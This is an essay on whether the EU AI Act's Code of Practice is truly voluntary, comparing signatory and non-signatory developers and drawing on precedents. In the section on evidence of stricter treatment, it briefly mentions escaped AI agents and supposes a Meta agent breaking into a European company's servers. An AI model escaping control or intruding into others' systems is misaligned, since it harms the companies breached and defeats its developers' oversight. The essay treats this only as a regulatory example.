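Four months is too short to settle the question. On 28 August, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) noted that the AI Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct, and formally that was still true in early December. The Commission moved at a similar speed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened its first formal proceedings, against X, in December 2023, about four months after the largest platforms had to comply, and imposed its first fine two years later.

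### What would show stricter treatment of non-signatories

To show that the AI Office was penalising companies for staying outside the Code, one would have to compare signatories and non-signatories that had similar models and had told the Office about as much. A count of requests would be a start but not enough, because the Office has a legitimate reason to ask more of companies it knows less about.

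| Evidence | Why it would matter | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A non-signatory sends the AI Office the same documents as a signatory, on the same schedule, and still gets many more requests | The AI Office could no longer say that it knew less about the company | A recent incident, a complaint or a warning from the scientific panel |
| After similar incidents, the Commission opens proceedings against a non-signatory but only holds talks with a signatory | This would be the closest thing to a direct comparison | More harm in the EU, or worse cooperation |
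| The AI Office rejects a non-signatory's safety measure but accepts the same measure from a signatory | The Act's duties are the same for both | Better evidence that the signatory's measure works |
| A non-signatory pays a much larger fine for the same breach | A large gap would look like a penalty for not signing | Higher turnover, a longer breach or clearer negligence |

The second kind of evidence could come soonest. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will set a precedent for how it handles escaped agents. Suppose a Meta agent then broke into a European company's servers, and Meta disclosed the break-in and answered the AI Office's questions as fully as the other two had. If the Commission opened formal proceedings much faster than it had against them, Meta would have a serious complaint. If it took about as long, that would suggest the incident mattered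 more than whether the company had signed the Code.

The Commission could make the comparison easier by publishing each year how many requests, evaluations and proceedings concerned signatories and how many concerned other companies. Reporting only totals for each group would make individual companies harder to identify, though readers might still guess some because few large developers are outside the Code. The Commission would also need to state how many companies were in each group and how many of their models had systemic risk, since ten requests to five companies is a higher rate than ten requests to fifty.

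## Whether providers have a real choice

The European Commission calls the Code voluntary, while some lawyers describe it as compulsory in practice. Four months of enforcement cannot settle the disagreement, but there is also evidence from what happened to companies that refused to sign, why their competitors signed, and how earlier voluntary rules in the EU turned out.

Confusion about whether the codes are voluntary predates the Act. In November 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the law, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for developers of large models. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member states had included codes of practice in its draft, but they appeared in the final text. Article 56 kept some of the contradiction, since no company has to join a code, but one that stays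 out has to prove its compliance in another way.

People who call the Code mandatory in practice may have different things in mind, so it helps to ask four questions:

1. Can a company refuse to sign and still offer its models in the EU?
2. What does refusing cost?
3. Can a company comply through measures that differ from the Code's?
4. Does the AI Office penalise refusal itself?

Providers are free not to sign the Code, and several large ones haven't, but they are much less free to ignore its contents. This is especially true for systemic risk, where the Act is vague and the Commission has endorsed only one detailed text.

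### Refusing and staying on the market

Meta rejected all three chapters and still offers Muse models in the EU. Alibaba has European customers too. The Act has no licensing system, so neither company needed the AI Office's permission.

EU case law offers a benchmark for when a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory. In *Fra.bo* (C-171/11, 2012), an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings lost its certificate from a private German body. The certificate was voluntary, but German rules presumed that certified fittings were lawful, and almost all German customers bought only certified ones. The Court of Justice found that the certifier controlled entry to the market in practice, and applied the EU's rules on free movement of goods to it.

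The Code is far from compulsory in practice. The AI Office cannot keep a model off the market just because its provider hasn't signed, and European businesses buy from non-signatories.

The law firm Paul Weiss quotes the official description of the Code as guidance on existing duties, "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". The Commission's best argument that providers have a real choice follows from this description. Without the Code, Google and OpenAI would still have to comply with Articles 53 and 55 and work out how to do so, as Meta does now. The Code gives companies one more option, and an extra option does not normally make anyone less free. The argument fails only if the Code changes what the regulator expects of companies that decline to sign it.

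The Commission also let companies opt out of chapters of the Code, as xAI did. In *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, Gustavo Gil Gasiola warned that requiring companies to adopt the whole Code would conflict with its voluntary nature and could put them off signing.

Some pledges are more voluntary than the Code. In September 2026, the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House pledge to keep their AI in check, which has no legal force, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). A company that ignores the Code, by contrast, still has to comply with the AI Act or risk a fine. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* calls the Code "voluntary yet legally-binding". The Code itself is not legally binding, but the phrase fairly describes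 the position companies are in.

Some of the anger over the Code is about the Act itself. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the letter from European companies that Meta cited asked for a two-year delay to the Act's rules for general-purpose models. That delay would have helped signatories and non-signatories equally.

### What refusal costs

A company that refuses to sign the Code has to design its own way of complying with the AI Act and defend it to the AI Office. It cannot join the Signatory Taskforce, may receive more requests for information, and will have no commitments under the Code to cite if the Commission fines it.

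Refusing to sign also saves a company money if it can satisfy the Act in other ways. It then does not have to hire outside evaluators before each major release, update its reports every six months or meet the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents. Meta can take this route because it has lawyers, safety staff and its own framework.

A small company may not have a real choice about signing the code. Suppose a start-up with 40 employees trains a model just above the threshold for systemic risk. It has to assess and mitigate that risk whether or not it signs. Signing gives it a ready-made method and lets it write shorter reports, while refusing means it has to develop its own method and persuade the Commission that the method is adequate. The start-up has the same legal right to refuse as Meta, but refusing would be much harder for it.

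Few companies are in that position so far. In *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the think tank interface, Soder and Prović (2025) reported that the Code's drafters meant the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies at any time. They estimated that the compute threshold then captured about 33 models. Some companies make several of these models, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks, but it will grow as training gets cheaper unless the Commission raises the threshold. Small companies whose models carry no systemic risk have an easier choice, because they can fill in the Code's documentation form without signing the Code.

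The tech industry complains that signing is burdensome too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, said the final Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). It found this especially worrying because the Code was supposed to clarify the law. The association could add that companies face a burden whether they sign or not, because signing requires extra measures and not signing brings extra scrutiny.

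That is a fair objection to the measures that go beyond the Act, such as outside testing. It is weaker for the rest, because the Act requires companies to document their models and control their risks even without the Code. A non-signatory can also reduce the extra scrutiny by giving the AI Office good information early. The association's argument would be much stronger if the Office kept asking for more even after receiving that information.

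Signing the Code carries a small legal risk under consumer law, but only for companies that advertise it. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, the EU long regarded self-regulation as a poor substitute for law, and changed its mind partly because its directive on unfair commercial practices gave voluntary codes a legal backstop. Under that directive, a company can mislead consumers by advertising that it follows a code while breaking a firm, verifiable commitment in it. National consumer authorities could in principle use this rule against a signatory that did so.

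### Complying by different measures

This is the best evidence for lawyers who see the Code as a de facto standard. They mostly accept that companies can refuse to sign, but they argue that a regulator with a vague law and one detailed text will measure every company against that text.

In April 2025, when the Code was still in its third draft, the law professor Martin Ebers argued in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* that companies could in theory comply by other means, but that the Code would probably shape how the Commission interpreted and enforced the Act. Anything the Code added to the Act would then affect companies that had never agreed to it. Ebers considered such additions an unconstitutional overreach because only lawmakers can add to the Act's duties.

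Ebers gave three main examples from the draft. Developers of the most powerful models would need outside evaluators before release. They would also have to make reasonable efforts to check whether copyrighted material had come from a crawler that obeyed robots.txt, and to reduce the risk that products built on their models repeatedly produced infringing content. The drafters dropped the crawler check but kept versions of the other two measures.

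He expected the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act, and compliance with it to carry a presumption of conformity, but neither happened. His constitutional objection is therefore much weaker, because a non-binding opinion cannot add duties to a law. His prediction about the Code's influence did not depend on either expectation.

Several other writers made similar predictions in July 2025. Soder and Prović called the Code's procedures "quasi-binding" and expected the Code to be the practical route for most companies, because it showed how the Commission was likely to read the Act. Gasiola thought it could become a regulatory benchmark even if some companies never signed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggested in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code could inspire binding rules later. The legal blog Privacy World suggested that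 some companies may have refused to sign because they feared that a voluntary text would gradually become "a de facto binding standard".

There are signs that people already treat the Code like law. The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 interprets the text as a lawyer would interpret a statute, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions and related law, and the purpose of each measure. It also applies *effet utile*, the EU law principle that a provision should be read so that it has a practical effect. The method alone proves little, because signatories need to know what they promised and lawyers interpret private contracts carefully too. But the AI Office now has a detailed official interpretation of how a developer should divide responsibility for risk, and nothing comparable for companies that organise themselves differently.

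Signatories use similar language. In its statement on signing, Anthropic referred to the Code's "mandatory Safety and Security Frameworks". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the Code, alongside a Californian statute, under the "baseline legal requirements" that the framework is meant to meet. Both companies chose to accept these requirements, but if their staff think of the Code as law, regulators and customers may start to as well.

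A voluntary measure could most directly become compulsory through Article 55, which requires state-of-the-art evaluation. That requirement could come to include outside testing as the field matures.

However, a practice does not become state of the art merely because many companies have promised to follow it; they have to show that it works. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring doubted that the Code would have much impact, since companies could ignore it and its advantages were not guaranteed.

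The best evidence that providers have a real choice would be a non-signatory that openly used a method different from the Code's and got the AI Office to accept it. There is no public example of this, nor of the Office rejecting a method because it differed from the Code's. Other companies would have much less reason to see the Code as a minimum if the Office published anonymous summaries of alternatives it had accepted.

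### Whether refusal is penalised

The Commission cannot fine a company for not signing. So far it has not publicly treated any non-signatory more harshly than a signatory, and its best-known inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which signed.

The milder treatment promised to signatories is harder to judge, because favouring one group can look like penalising the other. The fair comparison is with what the AI Office would do if there were no Code. Suppose it would send every developer ten questions. Sending signatories four and non-signatories ten would then reward signatories for information they have already provided, while sending non-signatories fifteen would penalise them for refusing to sign.

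In the Guidelines, the Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, but it does not specify whether this means more than signatories receive or more than the Office would otherwise have sent them. Its explanation, that it will know less about these companies, supports only the first meaning. The Commission could easily remove the doubt by stating that a company's refusal to sign will not itself be a reason to ask it for more information.

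The promise of good faith toward signatories in the first year is closer to a real reward for signing, and Gasiola described it as an effort to boost interest in the Code. But the Commission could not fine anyone that year, so signatories mostly gained reassurance.

### Why companies signed

If companies signed mainly because they feared the AI Office, that would be good evidence that they had no real choice. They have given other reasons in public, but they would be unlikely to admit that they signed out of fear.

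In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI presented its signature as part of an expansion in Europe, announcing a programme of data centres, education projects and government partnerships there. It wrote that EU countries were among its largest markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. It also argued that the Code reinforced safety practices it already had. But it made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving that version of the Code.

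Anthropic gave more weight to the Code's content. It had already argued that developers should have to document how they identify and reduce risks, and it saw the Code's frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It also valued flexibility, pointing out that it had revised that policy several times based on experience. A company that already wanted such rules for the whole industry gave up little by signing and might gain if competitors had to meet the same standard.

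The timing also suggests that the threat of extra requests did not decide the matter for every provider. Soder and Prović already counted OpenAI and Mistral as signatories on 17 July 2025, a day before the Commission published the Guidelines containing the warning. The two companies knew about the good-faith promise and may have expected something like the warning, but they had not yet seen the official terms for companies that did not sign.

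Google offers the strongest evidence for the view that companies signed under pressure. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. These are serious objections, and some resemble Meta's. Google signed anyway, hoping that the Code "as applied" would give Europeans quick access to AI tools, and promised to keep arguing for rules that favour innovation.

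A provider can sign reluctantly without being forced to, just as people often accept contracts with terms they dislike because the whole deal is worth it. Meta faced the same choice as Google and refused, and Google had at least as much money and legal expertise. Google may have had more to gain from signing, since its cloud division sells AI services to European businesses and public bodies, which tend to care about compliance. Signing would also give it a say in how the AI Office applied the Code. Privacy World suggested that some companies might sign partly to influence later versions.

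The reasons therefore look more like ordinary business calculations than responses to coercion, at least for the large developers. The Commission offered benefits, and companies weighed them against drawbacks that differed by company. Small signatories have said much less publicly about why they joined, so it is harder to tell whether they felt they had an alternative.

### Customers and public buyers

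A company that does not fear the AI Office may still worry about losing customers. According to Privacy World, signing could strengthen a developer's credibility and its relationships with the companies that build on its models.

A bank that builds a customer service tool on another company's model needs to know what the model can do and where it fails, and may have to explain the tool to its own regulators. The developer's signature on the Code is a convenient sign that this information exists. OpenAI has a form that European customers can use to request the model documentation they need under the AI Act, and that rightsholders can use to complain under the Code's Copyright chapter.

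But the bank needs the documentation, which the Act requires most developers to provide whether they sign or not. Meta could offer the bank the same information and a contractual promise to keep it up to date. Siemens has chosen to build on Alibaba's Qwen, so at least one very large European customer does not insist on a signatory. Most contracts are confidential, and some may well require adherence to the Code, but there is little public evidence that this is common.

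Governments buy so much that they could add to the pressure on providers by favouring signatories in their tenders, but EU procurement law makes this difficult. Public buyers have to choose criteria that relate to what they are buying, not to a supplier's general policies, and if they cite a technical standard they normally have to accept an equivalent. A ministry that wanted a chatbot could ask for test results like those in a Model Report. If it accepted bids only from signatories, Meta, which has not signed, would have a good case for challenging the tender.

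The effect on reputation is less predictable. OpenAI mentioned early in its July 2026 post on Europe that it had contributed to and endorsed the Code, evidently expecting readers to approve. Meta may have won some support by refusing to sign, especially among people who think the EU regulates too much. Neither company has much to lose with ordinary users, since few are likely to check the Commission's list of signatories before choosing a chatbot.

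### American state laws

Large developers increasingly have to do similar safety work at home. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires them to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has nearly identical text but is stricter in places, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The main differences from the Code are these:

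| | The Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full version to the AI Office, public summary where necessary | Published, with redactions where necessary | Published, with redactions where necessary |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | None for breaking the Code alone | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

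*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that California can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. California is stricter than the EU in this respect, because the Commission cannot fine a signatory merely for breaking the Code. However, fines under the AI Act itself are far higher than California's.

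These laws make signing the safety chapter less work, because a company can reuse much of what it does to comply with them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its official framework in California and the public summary of its framework under the Code. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the Code includes among its systemic risks but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. OpenAI calls its work on this risk exploratory and gives only a short description of it, rather than the three tiers it uses for cyberattacks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes the state laws as minimal and notes that they leave developers a lot of discretion over what to report about models they use internally.

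State law cannot explain the original decisions to sign, because the first list of signatories came out about two months before California's governor signed SB 53. It could help explain why no large developer has left. But it does not make the Copyright chapter easier to comply with, and it does little to ease compliance for smaller European companies, since California's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

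The same laws also make it easier to refuse to sign the Code. A company that has to write a safety framework for California can send it to the AI Office as the basis of its alternative means of compliance. Meta could do this, though it would have to fill the gaps. American law therefore gives companies more reason to do the safety work than to sign the Code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considered it too early to judge how the Code, California's law and similar rules in South Korea affect companies' practices or the risks from AI.

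### Who answers for the Code

The harder the Code is to ignore, the more it matters who wrote it. A text that sets the regulator's expectations for every developer arguably needs a democratic mandate, which an optional handbook would not.

Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) defends the drafting process as transparent and inclusive, and presents it as a playbook for making democratic decisions about AI. Soder and Prović compare it favourably with traditional standards bodies, which usually allow limited public input and may charge fees that exclude smaller organisations. For the code, independent experts had to weigh the views of more than a thousand participants. Soder and Prović also warn that such a process can become tokenism, with organisations taking part but having no influence.

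Ebers was much more critical. EU law has detailed rules for writing harmonised standards, but only Article 56 covers codes of practice, and it says little about procedure. He complained of an extremely short timetable, too many participants for proper discussion, and drafters who mostly lacked legal training or experience with standards. He also wrote that the Parliament had no input and member states no oversight. That was too strong, because the drafters met members of the Parliament and the AI Board between drafts, although neither body had a vote on the text.

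Model providers had better access to the drafters than other participants. The drafters held separate workshops with providers, but met most other groups live only in large plenary sessions where few people could speak. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites criticism that this process favoured industry over civil society. A reasonable defence is that Article 56 invites providers to participate and other groups to support the process, and that providers have to carry out the measures. Still, a company that helped write the rules and then signed them has had more of a choice than the public those rules are meant to protect.

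It is also unclear who is responsible if the Code turns out badly. Independent experts wrote it, companies signed it, and the Commission and the AI Board endorsed it, so each can blame the others. The experts also had to sign a confidentiality agreement that prevents them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's approval. This is hard to reconcile with the praise for transparency, though the public could read all three drafts. The Code's strongest claim to democratic authority is the endorsement, since the member states sit on the Board and the Commission answers to the Parliament.

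Unlike industry, some civil society groups worry that companies have too much freedom. The European Partnership for Democracy argues that in a democracy soft law should complement enforceable regulation, not replace it. The Code formally meets that test because the Act backs it with duties and fines, but whether it does so in practice depends on whether the Commission ever rejects a signatory's judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

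Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still partly define what compliance and safety mean, and that they decide which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. These decisions affect how safe a model is, but no rule requires companies to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The Code partly does this by requiring signatories to explain in their Model Reports why they consider the risks acceptable, but that explanation goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

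Industry and civil society can both be right about the Code. Companies find its strict procedural requirements burdensome, while critics worry because it largely lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

Civil society has a place on the AI Act's Advisory Forum. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the forum's members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as co-chair for non-commercial interests, and that the AI Office briefed them on its enforcement. The forum could be a useful check if the Office also consulted it on questions it discusses with signatories in the Taskforce.

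### The disinformation code

The EU has already moved one voluntary code closer to law. The Code of Practice on Disinformation, launched in 2018 and strengthened in 2022, included commitments on political advertising, fake accounts and fact-checking. Twitter, now X, left it in May 2023. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, replied that the company's obligations remained.

In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the text as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, effective from July. Joining is still voluntary, but independent auditors now have to check every year whether the largest platforms that signed keep their commitments.

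X left the EU's disinformation code and still operates in the EU, which suggests that a company can leave such a code without losing its market. The Commission opened proceedings against X seven months after it left, partly over how it dealt with manipulated information. But the €120 million fine that followed in December 2025 was for misleading blue check marks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The Commission also opened proceedings against Meta and TikTok, partly over disinformation or election risks, although both had signed the code.

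The precedent also shows how a company may react when a voluntary code becomes more binding. In January 2025, shortly before the endorsement, Google told the Commission that it would drop the fact-checking commitments. It could do this because signatories to that code chose individual commitments. The AI Code lets signatories opt out only of whole chapters, so a company that objected to one measure becoming more binding would have to drop the entire chapter containing it.

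The most important difference between the Digital Services Act and the AI Act is how they treat a refusal to join a code. Under recital 104 of the Digital Services Act, if a platform refuses an invitation to join a code without a proper explanation, the Commission can take this into account when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. The AI Act contains nothing similar. Lawmakers attached a consequence to refusal for platforms but not for model providers, which is a good argument against the AI Office treating refusal as suspicious.

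The two codes have also moved in different directions. The disinformation code began as industry self-regulation and became part of a legal system with compulsory audits. The AI Act backed the AI Code from the start, but in July 2026 lawmakers removed one formal way to strengthen it, the Commission's power to give it general validity. The AI Office's everyday practice could still make it stronger.

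### Harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are the classic example of voluntary rules that most companies follow. A manufacturer can design its own solution, but must then prove that it meets the law. Ebers notes that companies usually use the standard to avoid the extra cost and paperwork.

*James Elliott Construction* arose from a building in Dublin whose floors and walls cracked. The builder blamed crushed rock it had bought under a contract that required the rock to meet an Irish standard based on a European one. The Court of Justice accepted that a manufacturer could prove compliance with EU law without following the European standard. But it held that the standard still had legal effects and formed part of EU law, so the Court could interpret it. A text can therefore affect the law even if following it is voluntary. The Court also held, however, that the standard did not bind the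 Irish judges in deciding the contract dispute.

The Court may treat the Code in the same way, as Ebers expected, but the case for doing so is weaker. In *James Elliott*, the Court relied on the Commission's role in requesting the standard, supervising its development and publishing its reference in the Official Journal, and on the presumption of conformity for products that met it. The Code has official endorsement but no such presumption. Even a company that follows it has to show that its measures are good enough, so a company loses less by ignoring the Code than by ignoring a harmonised standard.

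In another way, the pressure to follow the Code may be stronger than the pressure to follow a European standard. A quarry that departs from a standard is one of thousands of manufacturers, so national authorities may never look at it. The AI Office supervises only a few dozen companies and knows which of them have signed, so a developer that doesn't follow the Code can expect the Office to notice.

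If there were a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, a company that met it would be presumed to comply with the AI Act, and one that didn't would have to explain its alternative to a regulator that supervises very few companies. Meta could still refuse to follow the standard, but it would give up much more than it does today by not signing the code.
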